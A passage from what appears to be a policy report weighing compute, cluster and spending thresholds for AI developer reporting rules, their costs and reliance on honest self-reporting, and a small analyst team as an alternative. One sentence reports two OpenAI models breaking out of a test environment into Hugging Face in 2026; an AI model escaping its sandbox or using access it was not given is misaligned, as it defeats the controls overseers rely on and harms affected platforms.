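| 10^23 | about 33 | $110,000 to $210,000 | DeepSeek LLM, Falcon 40B, Anthropic's 2021 assistant |

A threshold of 10^24 would have covered most of the important cases, but V2 would have crossed it by only 2%. Today the rule would apply to anyone with about a million dollars to spend on a training run. Many of those developers would be universities, small companies or open-source projects with no chance of reaching the frontier. Even at 10^26, the numbers are growing. Commerce expected zero to 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024, while Epoch AI projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030.

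Gains in training efficiency make any fixed compute threshold go out of date. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then three years from now a developer could match a model trained today with 10^25 operations by using about 1.3 × 10^24. The Commission can change its threshold, but it would have to lower it to catch efficient newcomers while larger budgets were pushing established developers over it.

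Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement costs rise as a threshold falls, because more people can break the rule. They expect governments to lose the ability to find undeclared sites first, while still being able to track new chips and monitor known sites. A cluster of 330 H100s is already too small to find reliably from satellite images, so a rule at 10^24 would depend almost entirely on honest reporting.

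### Clusters and spending as triggers

A reporting rule for clusters can give earlier notice than a rule for models, because companies buy chips before they train on them. If China had had a cluster rule with a threshold of 3 × 10^18 operations a second, High-Flyer would have had to report Fire-Flyer II almost two years before DeepSeek existed. But the financial press had already covered the chip purchase, and a report of the cluster's location and speed would not have shown what the cluster was for.

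About 3,000 H100s, which cost around $85 million, would now reach the same threshold. The threshold could instead be set at 1% of the speed of the world's fastest AI cluster. Fire-Flyer II would easily have qualified in 2021, as would the cluster that trained V3 in late 2024, when 1% of Colossus was about 1,000 H100s. By the end of 2026, 1% of the largest cluster was more than 10,000 H100s, so a company using V3's cluster would no longer have had to report it. A moving threshold limits the number of reports, but it eventually misses small clusters that more efficient training has made more useful.

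Efficiency gains are less likely to take a company below a spending threshold, because a company that learns to train more cheaply usually keeps its budget and trains more. Spending also includes the experiments that a threshold for a single model leaves out. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing budgets at the three companies they studied. A rule for anyone who raised or spent $100 million on AI development would have covered Anthropic in May 2021, Inflection in May 2022, Mistral in June 2023 and xAI in November 2023. It might also have covered High-Flyer, whose Fire-Flyer II cost about $155 million, although the firm could have said that the machine was for trading.

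Such a rule would have revealed little about the start-ups, because they announced their funding or disclosed it in filings, but it could still have given a government the right to question them. TII might not have been covered, since a run the size of Falcon 180B's would cost only $4 million to $8 million at the rental prices above. A company like Meituan would have to separate its AI spending from the rest of its accounts, and it could report a smaller figure by counting some chips as food delivery spending.

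### The cost and reliability of reports

Commerce estimated that its rule would take 15 companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called this a vast underestimate (CCIA, 2024). It asked Commerce to require reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and to give companies 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. It also warned that Commerce would struggle to review so much information quickly.

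If the trade group is right and the true figure is ten times higher, each company would spend about $333,000 a year at $100 an hour. That is at most 0.3% of the cost of renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations, but between 16% and 32% of the cost for a run of 10^24. The objection is therefore weak for the thresholds Commerce proposed, but much stronger for thresholds low enough to have included DeepSeek. A short form with the developer's name, location and planned compute would cost small companies far less and would be enough for early warning.

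Reporting rules also depend on developers being honest. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish checking what developers have declared from making sure they have declared everything. A notification rule by itself does neither. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on self-declarations. They asked the EU to develop the ability to check companies' claims, including those about compute.

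Even a well-known developer may not tell regulators first when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

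### A small team of readers

Commerce expected companies to spend 5,000 hours on its rule, the equivalent of two or three full-time jobs. A government could instead pay a few analysts to read company filings, technical papers and the foreign-language press. Five analysts at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $1 million a year, less than renting the computers for a single training run of 10^24 operations.

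Such a team could have read about Fire-Flyer II in Chinese in January 2021, TII's language-model programme that December, Inflection's SEC filing in May 2022 and High-Flyer's plan to build large models in April 2023. No reporting threshold in force today would have given earlier notice of any of these developers. The team would not have needed legal power over a company in Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi, and more efficient training would not have kept it from noticing a company.

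A team reading published material would also have produced many reports on companies that never reached the frontier, such as Adept and Aleph Alpha, and someone would have had to decide which ones deserved attention. The team could not have found unpublished information, such as the quality of the Claude model that Anthropic kept private in 2022 or a training run planned by Safe Superintelligence. A government needs legal powers to get this information, and it has to know whom to ask. The US Commerce Department had to identify developers before it could send out its survey in January 2024, and a team of readers could have compiled that list.
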